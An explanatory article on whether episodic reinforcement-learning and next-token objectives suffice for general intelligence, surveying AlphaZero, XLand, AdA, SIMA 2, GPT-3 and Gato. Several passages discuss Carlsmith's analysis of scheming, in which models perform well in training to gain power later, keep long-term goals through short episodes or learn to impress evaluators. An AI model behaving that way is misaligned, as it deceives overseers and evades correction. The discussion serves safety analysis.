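# Whether episodic and next-token training can produce general intelligence

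## What episodic and next-token objectives are, and what is claimed for them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to raise or lower a measured quantity, called the training objective. In most landmark AI systems, the objective has covered only a short or fixed span, such as whether the program won a single game, whether it solved a single problem, or how much probability it gave to the next piece of a text. How general a system can such objectives produce, and are they enough for general intelligence, meaning the ability to handle about as wide a range of tasks as people can, including unfamiliar ones?

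### Reward, return and reset

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, describes a loop in which the agent, the part that learns and decides, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. One time step later, the agent receives a single number as its reward, and the environment is in a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto warn against adding a reward for capturing pieces, because the program might find a way to capture pieces and still lose.

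Where the interaction falls naturally into separate stretches, such as games or trips through a maze, each stretch is an episode. An episode ends with a reset: the environment returns to a starting state, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one went. If an episode has T steps with rewards r_1 to r_T, its return, the quantity that training pushes up, is

G = r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + ... + γ^(T−1)r_T

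The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Every reward in the episode counts in full when γ = 1, and only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0. A reward on the hundredth step keeps about 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only about 0.003% at γ = 0.9. The length of the episode therefore sets only an upper limit on the training horizon, which is how far into the future the objective counts the consequences of an action.

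A continuing task, such as running a chemical process or the working life of a robot, has no final step and no reset. The sum of rewards could be infinite, so the usual remedy is a discount factor γ below 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. The weight of distant consequences shrinks but never reaches zero, whereas in an episodic task nothing after the last step counts.

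The same task can be framed as episodic or continuing. In Sutton and Barto's example, a cart must keep a pole upright. A designer can treat each attempt as an episode and give a reward of +1 for every step before the pole falls, or treat the whole history as one continuing task, with discounting and a reward of −1 at each fall. Both returns favour keeping the pole up as long as possible. "Episodic" therefore describes how the designer chose to score the task, and not necessarily the task itself.

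### The next-token loss

Language models start from a different objective. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. Pretraining lowers a loss which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as the sum of the negative log probabilities of the tokens that actually came, averaged over the training texts. For one text x_1, ..., x_T it is

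L = −[log P(x_1) + log P(x_2 | x_1) + ... + log P(x_T | x_1, ..., x_(T−1))]

Suppose a text has three tokens and a model assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each given the tokens before it. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The model's probability for the whole text is the product of the three, 1/64, and the negative logarithm of 1/64 is also 6. The two match for any text because the probability of a sequence is the product of these conditional probabilities. Lowering the next-token loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of whole documents. Calling the model a mere predictor of the next word understates what the objective scores, although it describes the mechanics accurately.

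In pretraining, a model's predictions have no consequences in the reinforcement-learning sense. The text already exists, so a poor guess at one position does not change the next token. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) accordingly classes pretraining as behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded behaviour from a fixed dataset. A passage's truth or usefulness affects the loss only insofar as it helps predict what people wrote.

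### One answer, or one run of an agent, as an episode

After pretraining, developers usually also apply reinforcement learning, and this stage is again divided into episodes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives an example. The researchers first trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which of several responses people would prefer. In each episode of the reinforcement learning stage, the language model received a random customer prompt and wrote a response, and the episode ended once the reward model had scored it. Lambert describes this as the standard arrangement, in which each episode consists of one prompt and one completion, the completion doesn't affect the next prompt, and implementations normally leave out discounting.

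Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. The structure of the episode does not change. Zhang and colleagues describe the one-answer case as a decision problem with a single step, T = 1, in which the whole response is the action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) instead treats each token as an action, and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state. In both descriptions, scoring stops at the end of the answer, but the episode can still be long. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before its final answer, and all of them fall inside the episode, so training can reinforce an early step whose benefit appears only at the end.

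Training a language model as an agent makes the episode longer still. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), an episode starts with a goal in ordinary language and a first observation. The model writes out some reasoning, issues an action such as a tool call or a piece of code, receives the next observation, and repeats the process. The usual reward, according to Zhang and colleagues, is one amount for completing the task, possibly smaller amounts for progress, and zero otherwise. No reward is counted after the run ends, however long it is. If the agent's code passes the tests today but proves impossible to maintain next year, the return does not reflect that unless whoever scored the run anticipated it.

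### How long an episode really is

The unit a developer calls an episode may differ from the span of time over which training shapes behaviour. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the two in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether advanced systems might perform well in training as a means of gaining power later ("scheming"). The *intuitive episode* is the natural-seeming unit at the end of which developers give a reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is roughly the stretch of time that training actively pressures the model to optimize over. A consequence falls within it only if the weight updates causally depend on that consequence. In Carlsmith's example, training runs from January 1 to July 1. The incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update could respond to anything later, and it may be far shorter.

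The episode a designer defines can differ from the incentivized episode. Suppose that every day an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and the designer defines each day as an episode. If training teaches the agent to take the 1, the day is also the incentivized episode. If the agent learns to give away the 10, the incentives extend across days, whatever the designer intended. Carlsmith reports similar experiments by Krueger and colleagues from 2020. Simple policy-gradient methods, which make actions more probable when reward follows them, learned to take the 1. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes learned to cooperate, and with certain settings did so almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm formally took no account of reward in later episodes. Selecting among trained agents can also create incentives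 across episodes. If developers train many agents on a hundred games each and keep whichever does best in the last game, they favour agents that sacrificed earlier games to do better in the last one.

Carlsmith points out that next-token training can push a language model to prepare for later tokens, even if each prediction is called a separate episode. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, later positions in a text use computations made at earlier positions. Training on errors at later tokens therefore adjusts the earlier computations too.

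Carlsmith concedes that the boundary of the incentivized episode is tricky to define and hard to measure. It is still the right basis for deciding how long an episode is, because what matters is what training puts pressure on, and neither a label nor a reset determines that. The two senses of "episode" will usually coincide in ordinary cases, where the environment resets fully and one episode cannot affect another.

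### Three spans that are easily confused

Even if we knew the exact length of the incentivized episode, we still wouldn't know how far ahead the trained system can plan or how far into the future its goals extend. For example, a model can draft a ten-year plan for a pension fund even if its training scored only single answers, each about a minute after the prompt.

Training on short episodes could teach a model long-range planning if it rewards actions for their expected long-term effects. Carlsmith considers a company that wants a model to raise its profit over the next year. Letting the model act, waiting a year, and repeating this many times would take far too long. The company could instead reward, within minutes, actions that a competent evaluator expects to raise long-run profit. If the evaluator is good enough, the best way for the model to score well may be to become good at raising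 long-run profit. However, the model may also become good at impressing the evaluator, and an evaluator who cannot see three years ahead will miss harms that would have been penalized if rewards depended on actual results. A model can therefore learn long-range planning from short episodes, but the information about distant consequences must come from an evaluator, pretraining text, or a simulation that runs faster than the world.

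Training on short episodes might also give a model long-term goals. Carlsmith observes that a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes might acquire the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time, and that this goal might do just as well in training. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected for concern about what happens in a trillion years, yet some people have that concern. The analogy shows that goals can extend beyond the timescale of the process that formed them, but not how often this happens in neural networks.

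### A general algorithm and a general system

"General" is also ambiguous. A general algorithm is a training method that works in many domains when people run it afresh in each. For example, DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, to train a separate network for each board game. A general system is a single trained network that can handle many domains, including tasks it wasn't trained on. Sutton and Barto argue for general algorithms. They propose that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to three signals, for actions, states and rewards, though they allow that this may not represent every such problem usefully. Even a method that applied to every problem could still produce a separate specialised network for each.

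Current practice with language models mixes the two. Lambert describes a popular but far from universal recipe in which developers train a separate specialist for each of several domains, largely by reinforcement learning, and then train a single student model to match the specialists. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each drew on more than ten specialists, and Kimi K3 drew on nine. The student is one network that covers many domains, so it goes well beyond a general algorithm. But the developers chose those domains in advance, and the number of domains is poor evidence of how the student would do on a task that had no specialist. Performance on such tasks is the better test of a general system.

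### What people may mean by "sufficient"

The claim that these objectives suffice for general intelligence comes in three strengths.

The weakest claim is that these objectives suffice in principle, meaning that there is some supply of text or episodes for which the best-scoring system, given unlimited computing power, would be generally intelligent. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, that all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing an expected sum of rewards, lends this some support. But the hypothesis is about how to express a goal, and it doesn't imply that the sum may stop at the end of an episode or that any training process would find the best policy. To refute the in-principle claim, a critic would have to identify an ability that wouldn't improve the score under any choice of data or episodes.

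A stronger claim is that the objectives suffice in practice, given enough varied data and computing power, in amounts that people can actually obtain. Whether this is true depends largely on the time and resources training needs and on which solutions it happens to find. Carlsmith's year of waiting for profits is therefore a difficulty for this claim, though not for the in-principle one. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on single answers neglects the sequential decisions that real settings demand, and they look to reinforcement learning on multi-step runs to supply planning, memory and tool use. Their argument is compatible with the in-practice claim for episodic objectives as a class, because their remedy lengthens the episode rather than removing it.

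The strongest claim is that the objectives suffice alone, so that after training ends, the weights stay fixed and the system needs no further learning during use. This is compatible with in-context learning, in which a model improves from examples or experience in its input, because the weights do not change, but not with continual learning, which changes what the system knows as it works. If fixed systems failed at jobs that require months of accumulated experience, the claim that the objectives suffice alone would be false, but the in-practice claim might still hold, because developers could keep applying the same objectives while the system was in use.

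Whether these objectives suffice matters for safety, because if they do, developers could build very capable systems without ever rewarding long-run outcomes. Carlsmith suggests training on shorter-horizon tasks as one fairly simple way to lower the risk of scheming, and the training method MONA is designed to keep the span of optimization short. But episodic training does not guarantee that a system's goals end with the episode. It penalizes a longer-term goal only when pursuing that goal reduces reward within the episode. A goal that never does so, such as wanting gold coins over all time, can persist through training.

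## Agents trained by reward within an episode, from board games to simulated worlds

Games suit episodic training well because each one has a beginning, an end and a score, and a computer can play millions of them. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts how the first version of DQN, a simple neural network, learned to play Atari video games in 2013 from screen pixels alone. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players, by four games to one, a result experts had thought was at least ten years away. Later, OpenAI Five was competitive with top professionals at Dota 2, a team battle game, as was AlphaStar at StarCraft II, a game of building and war. For each of these systems, an episode was a single game or match.

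Skill at one game did not carry over to another. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, observe that agents such as AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five can often play only the games they trained on, and that a change of goal can make them fail catastrophically. The methods DQN, MuZero (a successor to AlphaZero that learns how a game works instead of receiving the rules) and DreamerV3 (which practises inside a learned model of its surroundings) each worked on many games or tasks, but their developers trained a new network for each one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) also trained a separate network for each game with AlphaZero, which they introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

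Three later projects at DeepMind trained one network for many tasks. Stooke and colleagues built XLand, a simulated world that generates its own games, and trained an agent to play them. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand and trained an agent called AdA. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind trained a language model to play commercial video games.

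| System | One episode | Length | Reward | Domains | One network for all? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | One game against itself | Until the game ends or reaches a move limit | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, at the end only | Chess, shogi and Go | No, one for each game | Silver and colleagues |
| XLand agent | One generated task | 900 steps (2 minutes) | 1 for each step on which the goal holds | One simulated environment with a vast number of games | Yes | Stooke and colleagues |
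| AdA | One to six trials at the same task | 75 to 300 steps (10 to 40 seconds) per trial | Only while the goal holds | One simulated environment with over 10^40 possible tasks | Yes | *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* |
| SIMA 2 | | | Scores from a Gemini model, during self-improvement | Three research environments and seven commercial games in training | Yes | *SIMA 2* |

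### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero starts with the rules of the game but no human games, opening theory or piece values. Its neural network takes in a board position s and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights are random at first, so both outputs are initially useless.

The program then plays against itself. Before each move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations, which build a tree of possible continuations from the current position. At every branch, a simulation favours moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried, to which the network assigns a high probability, and that have led to positions with high values of v. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move from the current position and turns the counts into a set of probabilities, π. It picks its move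 at random according to π, then does the same for the other side.

When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value estimate with the final result. If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move goes on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If that player loses, it is 1.44. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. If the search gives the only two legal moves probabilities of 70% and 30%, a network that gives each move 50% has a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms, and one that matches the search has the lowest possible loss, 0.61. The third term penalises large weights, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty.

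The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. The second term trains the network to predict immediately the moves that the search took 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better predictions and can find even better moves.

### How a final score teaches good opening moves

The final result z of a game is the target for the value estimate v at every position in it, so every position provides a training signal even though no individual move is scored. The result of one game is a noisy target, since a good opening move still gets the label −1 if the player loses by blundering on move 40. Over many games, this noise tends to cancel. The squared error is smallest when v equals the average result of games that pass through a position, so the network learns to estimate that average.

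Suppose that a thousand games began with move A, and that the player who chose it won 500, drew 300 and lost 200. The average result is 0.3. If the player who chose move B won 400 games, drew 300 and lost 400, the average is 0. The search now finds higher values in the branch that starts with A and visits it more often, π shifts towards A, and the network learns to propose A. The search can compare the moves without reaching the end of the game, because v estimates the result from the last position it examines.

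The agent also tends to learn to judge late positions before earlier ones. When few moves remain, some simulations reach the end of the game, where the rules give the true score. As the agent gets better at playing these late positions, the results of whole games become a better guide to the value of earlier positions. The loss has no discount, so a result a hundred moves away counts in full, and the training horizon is the entire game.

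AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and used 44 million games, generated on 5,000 specialised processors. Silver and colleagues report that in 100-game matches at one minute a move, AlphaZero recorded 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It won 90 games and lost eight against the champion shogi program Elmo, and won 60 and lost 40 against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so the trained network was guiding the search to far fewer, better-chosen lines of play.

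The researchers kept the algorithm's settings the same for all three games, apart from scaling the random noise that encourages exploration. The title of the journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (*Science*, 2018), therefore describes the algorithm accurately, but each trained network is specialised for one game. The chess network takes in 119 layers of 8 × 8 squares and the shogi network 362 layers of 9 × 9, so the chess network cannot receive a shogi position as input. The method also relies on an exact simulator and an exact way to judge results, both of which the rules of the games provide.

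### The discount factor in a long match

For OpenAI Five, an episode is a Dota 2 match with thousands of decisions, and the discount factor, γ, matters as much as the end of the match. The weight of a reward halves with every ln 2/(−ln γ) steps of delay, or roughly 0.69/(1 − γ). If, for round numbers, a program acts ten times a second, a forty-minute match has 24,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, the weight halves every 693 steps, or about 69 seconds, so at the start of the match a victory at the end has less than a billionth of its full weight. With a factor of 0.9999, the weight halves about every eleven and a half minutes, and the victory keeps about 9% of its weight.

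The episode is the same match in both cases, but the training horizon is ten times longer in the second. With the smaller discount factor, the agent can learn the value of early actions only from rewards that come soon after them. A designer can supply such rewards, for gold collected or ground taken, but this carries the risk that Sutton and Barto describe for captured chess pieces. A larger discount factor lets the agent learn from the real objective, but the return for each early action then includes the effects of thousands of later ones, which makes it harder to tell what any single action contributed.

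### XLand: generating the tasks

To get a general system, the designer must put many tasks into the objective itself. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this objective as

max over π of E_(e,g)[r_g(s_0, a_0) + r_g(s_1, a_1) + ... + r_g(s_(T−1), a_(T−1))]

Here π is the policy (no longer AlphaZero's search probabilities), e is an environment, g is a task and r_g is the reward for that task. E is the average over environments, tasks and chance events within an episode. The objective is to find one policy that does well across all the environments and tasks. It is still episodic, and any breadth has to come from the range of environments and tasks in the average.

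Stooke and colleagues built XLand to make that range enormous. Each world is a landscape of platforms and ramps, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A program generates each task by combining a world, a goal for each player and a choice of other players. It builds goals by joining simple relations, such as holding, seeing, or being near or on something, with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a player might meet a goal either by holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or by standing near the yellow sphere while in sight of an opponent who isn't holding it. Worlds of 9 × 9 tiles alone allow more than 10^16 layouts, and the researchers calculate that there are over 10^37 different two-player games.

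The agent receives its own goal and a first-person view, but it never observes its reward, so during play it must work out from what it sees whether it has succeeded. The training algorithm uses the reward to change the agent's weights.

Most random tasks are useless for training because they are too easy or too hard. The researchers therefore tested each candidate task by having both the current agent and a policy of random actions play it ten times. They kept the task only if the agent seldom scored highly but usually beat the random policy, and the random policy did badly. They trained whole populations of agents, each agent with its own thresholds for this filter, and from time to time replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. When a population finished training, the next one began by imitating its best agent, for five generations in all.

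The first two generations used a different reward, which encouraged exploration by alternately rewarding the agent for reaching its goal and for undoing it. The discount factor fell to zero at each switch between the two, so rewards after a switch did not count towards the actions before it. This deliberately made the training horizon shorter than the two-minute episode. Removing any one of this cut-off, the special reward or the task filter produced agents that scored in fewer tasks, and with all three removed the agent learned nothing meaningful. In a later experiment, removing the filter reduced performance on the harder tasks by about 65%.

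These results suggest that episodic reward alone did not make XLand's agents general. Reinforcement learning failed on a fixed spread of tasks, but worked when a second process kept choosing episodes at the edge of the agent's ability and a third kept copying the agents that did well across the widest range of tasks. That copying selects for breadth, which no single episode's return can measure. Carlsmith describes the same kind of selection in agents that developers keep or discard after many games.

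### What XLand's agent did with unfamiliar tasks

Stooke and colleagues excluded two groups of tasks from training. The first was a test set of 1,678 pairings of a world with a game, each played with seven sets of other players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The second was a set of 42 handwritten tasks, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Some of these contained situations that the training generator could produce very rarely or never. The agent had to attempt both groups zero-shot, meaning without further training.

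The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, including every one that a human could solve, but this required only one rewarded step out of 900. Its scores relative to those of the best combination of previously trained agents are better evidence. Its median score was 112% of that benchmark, and its tenth-percentile score, which reflects its weaker tasks, was 82%. Scores can exceed 100% because the benchmark is not perfect play. On the hand-written tasks, the agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900, which is at least 65% of what perfect play would have earned.

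Some of the agent's behaviour looks like experimentation. In one task it had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It rearranged the cubes for most of a minute and stopped when it happened on a correct arrangement. In another task, the target was on an upper floor with no ramp. Training tasks could never start this way. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the throwing may have been a search for a hidden ramp or a habit of moving objects around when nothing else works. Either way, the agent recognised and used the accidental ramp.

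The researchers also changed the agent's goal in the middle of an episode. In training, the goal had stayed the same throughout each episode, which is also an assumption of Zhu's formula. They drew 500 tasks from the test set, all with goals made of a single relation, and lengthened the episode by half. The agent had one goal for the first third and another for the rest. It scored almost the same on the second goal whether it kept its memory or had it wiped at the switch, as at the start of a new episode.

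So the agent had not learned a routine that only works from the start of an episode, and its memory of the old goal did not interfere with pursuing the new one. But the test was easy. The other players stood still, the goals were the simplest kind, and the agent received the new goal as an input at every step, so it never had to detect the change itself. It also didn't need to use anything it had learned under the first goal to achieve the second.

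The agent's failures are at least as informative as its successes. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and was trapped. It had trained only in worlds where players could escape from anywhere, and its behaviour suited those worlds. It could use one makeshift ramp but failed tasks that required several. In another task, it had to lead a player who was following it onto a particular floor. It failed because it never experimented to see how the other player would respond.

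Further training quickly fixed some of these failures. The researchers trained the agent for another 100 million steps on individual hand-written tasks, which took about half an hour, and its reward rose by 340% on average. Its score across these tasks rose from at least 39% of the maximum to 77%, and it learned to lead its follower onto the right floor. A new network given the same extra training reached only 9%, so the agent's general training clearly made new tasks easier to learn. The extra training was quick only in computing time, since at 900 steps to two minutes, 100 million steps amount to about 154 days of continuous play.

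### AdA: learning a new task within one episode

The XLand agent had one attempt at each task and could see its rules, whereas AdA had several attempts at tasks that could hide part of their rules. The Adaptive Agents Team added "production rules" to XLand. Under one such rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they touch, and a purple cube appear. A task could hide the objects in a rule, the condition that triggers it, or the entire rule. The agent could discover a hidden rule only by trying combinations, and a wrong combination might destroy an object it needed. The team compares some of these tasks to a toy version of experimental chemistry.

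AdA separated environment resets from memory resets, which usually coincide. The environment returned to its starting state after each trial, but the agent kept its memory until the end of the episode, which lasted one to six trials. Exploration in the first trial could therefore increase reward in the third, and training could reinforce that exploration because both trials belonged to the same episode. If each trial had been its own episode, with memory wiped at the end, the agent would have had no reason to explore for the sake of later trials. In Carlsmith's terms, the resets between trials fall inside the incentivized episode.

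This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning. Training on many tasks slowly changes the network's weights until it can learn a new task quickly through its memory alone. After training, any improvement from trial to trial is in-context learning. Although the training reward is always episodic, it produces a learning procedure as well as a set of habits.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that AdA adapted within minutes to tasks it had not seen in training, including some that people had written by hand. In one example, it explored, found a working solution after about 20 seconds of experience, and improved on it in later trials. The team also tested it with numbers of trials that were not used in training. AdA adapted on a similar timescale to human players who had practised in the environment. It could also use a first-person demonstration of a task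 as a prompt, much as a language model uses examples.

As with XLand, this took more than the reward. The team chose training tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, since most tasks drawn at random were too hard or too easy for it to learn from. The design of the memory also mattered. A standard recurrent network, which compresses everything it has seen into a single running summary, could not adapt in these tasks. Networks that could retrieve information from particular earlier moments did much better, and a version of the transformer did best. Two systems trained with the same objective on the same kinds of episode can therefore differ greatly in how general they are.

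AdA's longest training episodes lasted four minutes, split into six 40-second trials. When an episode ends, the agent's memory is erased, along with everything it learned about that task, and the next episode starts from the same weights. AdA can therefore learn a new puzzle in a few minutes, but it cannot build expertise from a week of solving puzzles.

XLand's tasks differ in their layouts, goals, opponents and hidden rules, but players always move and handle objects in the same way, the physics does not change, and the worlds are built from a limited set of parts. The XLand agent and AdA are therefore general only within one family of simulated worlds, and neither could play chess or read a sentence.

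### SIMA 2: many worlds, but a different source of knowledge

SIMA 2 crosses that boundary, at least within video games. It sees the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse, as a human player does, with no access to the game's internal data. It trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky*, *Valheim* and *Goat Simulator 3*. The SIMA Team measured its performance in two games absent from its training, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and *Minecraft*, where it was tested on 50 tasks. The team also observed the agent in a third unfamiliar game, *The Gunk*, and in photorealistic scenes that another model, Genie 3, generated on demand. According to the team, the agent generalised well to these settings and came much closer to human performance than its predecessor.

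*SIMA 2* notes that earlier agents that learned from scratch largely failed outside the settings they had trained in. The SIMA 2 agent is instead built on a version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, which had already learned from a vast amount of text and images. The team trained this model further to imitate recorded play, mostly by people. They also mixed in some of the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on, which they found crucial for preserving the model's ability to reason and converse.

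The agent learns from reward during a self-improvement stage. One Gemini model proposes tasks in an unfamiliar environment, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. The SIMA Team reports that the agent can learn new skills this way without human demonstrations in that environment. This method does not need a game's built-in score, but the agent can learn only what the scoring model can recognise.

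The resulting system is wider-ranging than AdA but provides weaker evidence about what episodic reward can do, because an agent that starts with basic knowledge, such as what an axe is for, has much less to learn from reward. Gemini's training data probably includes a great deal of text about *Minecraft*, and the SIMA Team chose those tasks partly to see how far such knowledge would help. *ASKA* is a cleaner test because it came out only in June 2024, but it still involves gathering wood, making tools and building a village. Other games in the training set involve the same activities, and people have written about them many times.

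## Language models trained to predict the next token, and the reasoning models built on them

SIMA 2 could draw on broad knowledge because Gemini had already learned from text and images. Language models gained similar breadth over several years, at first from next-token prediction alone. From about 2024, developers added large amounts of training with episodic reward to produce reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

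### Tasks that nobody put in the objective

Learning to translate, do arithmetic or answer questions can lower the next-token loss, even though the loss makes no reference to these tasks, because people's writing is full of examples of them. Suppose a web page contains the words "the French for cheese is fromage". A model that hasn't learned any French might give "fromage" a probability of 0.001, which adds about 6.9 to the loss in natural logarithms. A model that gives it 0.9 adds only about 0.1. Training therefore favours weights that translate the word correctly, although nobody has labelled the sentence as a translation exercise.

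In 2019, OpenAI's researchers speculated that a language model with enough capacity will learn to infer and perform the tasks that text demonstrates, because doing so improves its predictions (their paper, quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*). They tested this idea by trying GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, zero-shot on a wide variety of tasks.

GPT-2 could do some of these tasks, but mostly badly. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of how much its words overlapped with those of the correct answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best systems were more than 35 points ahead by the following year. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-2 scored 4%.

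### GPT-3 and learning from examples in the prompt

Researchers usually improved a model's score on a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues wanted a model that did not need fine-tuning, just as people can pick up a new language task from a brief instruction. They trained GPT-3 in much the same way as GPT-2, but with 175 billion weights and more varied text, and then kept the weights fixed.

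"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained only an instruction. In the one-shot condition, it also contained one worked example. In the few-shot condition, it contained as many examples as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in, usually between 10 and 100. A few-shot prompt for translation would list English sentences with their French versions and end with an English sentence, which the model would translate by continuing the text. Any gain from the examples was in-context learning, since the network's weights did not change.

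| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (overlap score, out of 100) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA (accuracy) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-3 answered the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA without consulting any documents. With a few examples in its prompt, it scored higher than fine-tuned models under the same restriction. Those examples could not have supplied the answers to new questions. Presumably they showed the model what sort of answer to give, and the knowledge was already in its weights.

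Other tests relied less on recall. GPT-3 could often unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic, and use an invented word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. The researchers also trained smaller models, starting at 125 million weights, and found that the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts often grew with model size. But GPT-3 struggled with some tests of reading comprehension, and with judging whether one statement follows from another.

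Two problems limit what these results show about generality. The first is that training text from the web may include the test questions. Brown and colleagues searched for overlaps and found little effect on most tests, though they withheld or flagged a few results that the overlap could have inflated. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that GPT-3 may have recognised tasks it had met in training rather than learned new ones from the prompt. Brown and colleagues expressly left this question open. Recognising a familiar task from a few examples is useful, but it is a narrower ability than learning an unfamiliar one.

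### What falling loss brought with it

GPT-3 prompted some people to ask what would happen if the prediction loss kept falling. *Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that a model whose predictions of unseen text kept improving would eventually have to capture every pattern in language, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. Such a model would have no single goal of its own. It could continue a politician's speech or her opponent's about equally well. The essay allows that the loss might stop falling too soon, because some of the necessary predictions are too hard to learn or because the available text contains too little information to improve them.

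In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper reports the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet had any reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the next-token loss averaged over all the tokens in the test text, in natural logarithms, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

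GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. These figures correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. The increases look modest, but Pachocki associates GPT-3.5 with fluent conversation, GPT-4 with productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning (writing intermediate steps before an answer), and the later model with solutions to open problems in mathematics.

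This supports the claim that training on one simple objective can produce many abilities, but it doesn't let anyone predict them. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. The public never used most of these models in their base form. For ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 further on human feedback, using methods like those it had developed for InstructGPT.

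### Gato: images, text and actions in one stream

A next-token model can also predict actions. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, a single transformer that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato had 1.2 billion weights, few enough for it to control a robot in real time.

To train one network on such different material, the researchers turned all of it into one kind of sequence:

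- Text became whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, one for each word or word fragment.
- Images became squares of 16 × 16 pixels, in reading order.
- Button presses became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous quantities, such as the turning force at a robot's joint, went onto a scale from −1 to 1, which the researchers divided into 1,024 equal bins. They added 32,000 to the bin number to keep it clear of the numbers for text. A force of zero falls in bin 512 and becomes token 32,512.

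A game or a robot's movement then reads as a sentence of a strange kind: the tokens for what the agent observed, a separator, the tokens for what it did, and then the next observation. The loss for a sequence of L tokens is

loss = −[m_1 log P(x_1) + m_2 log P(x_2 | x_1) + ... + m_L log P(x_L | x_1, ..., x_(L−1))]

This is the ordinary next-token loss with each term multiplied by m, which is 1 if the token represents text or an action and 0 if it represents an image or another observation. Gato therefore receives observations as input but isn't trained to predict them. To act, Gato generates the tokens for one action, software converts them into a button press or a joint movement, and the environment returns a new observation. A demonstration at the start of the sequence specifies the task, much as examples do for GPT-3.

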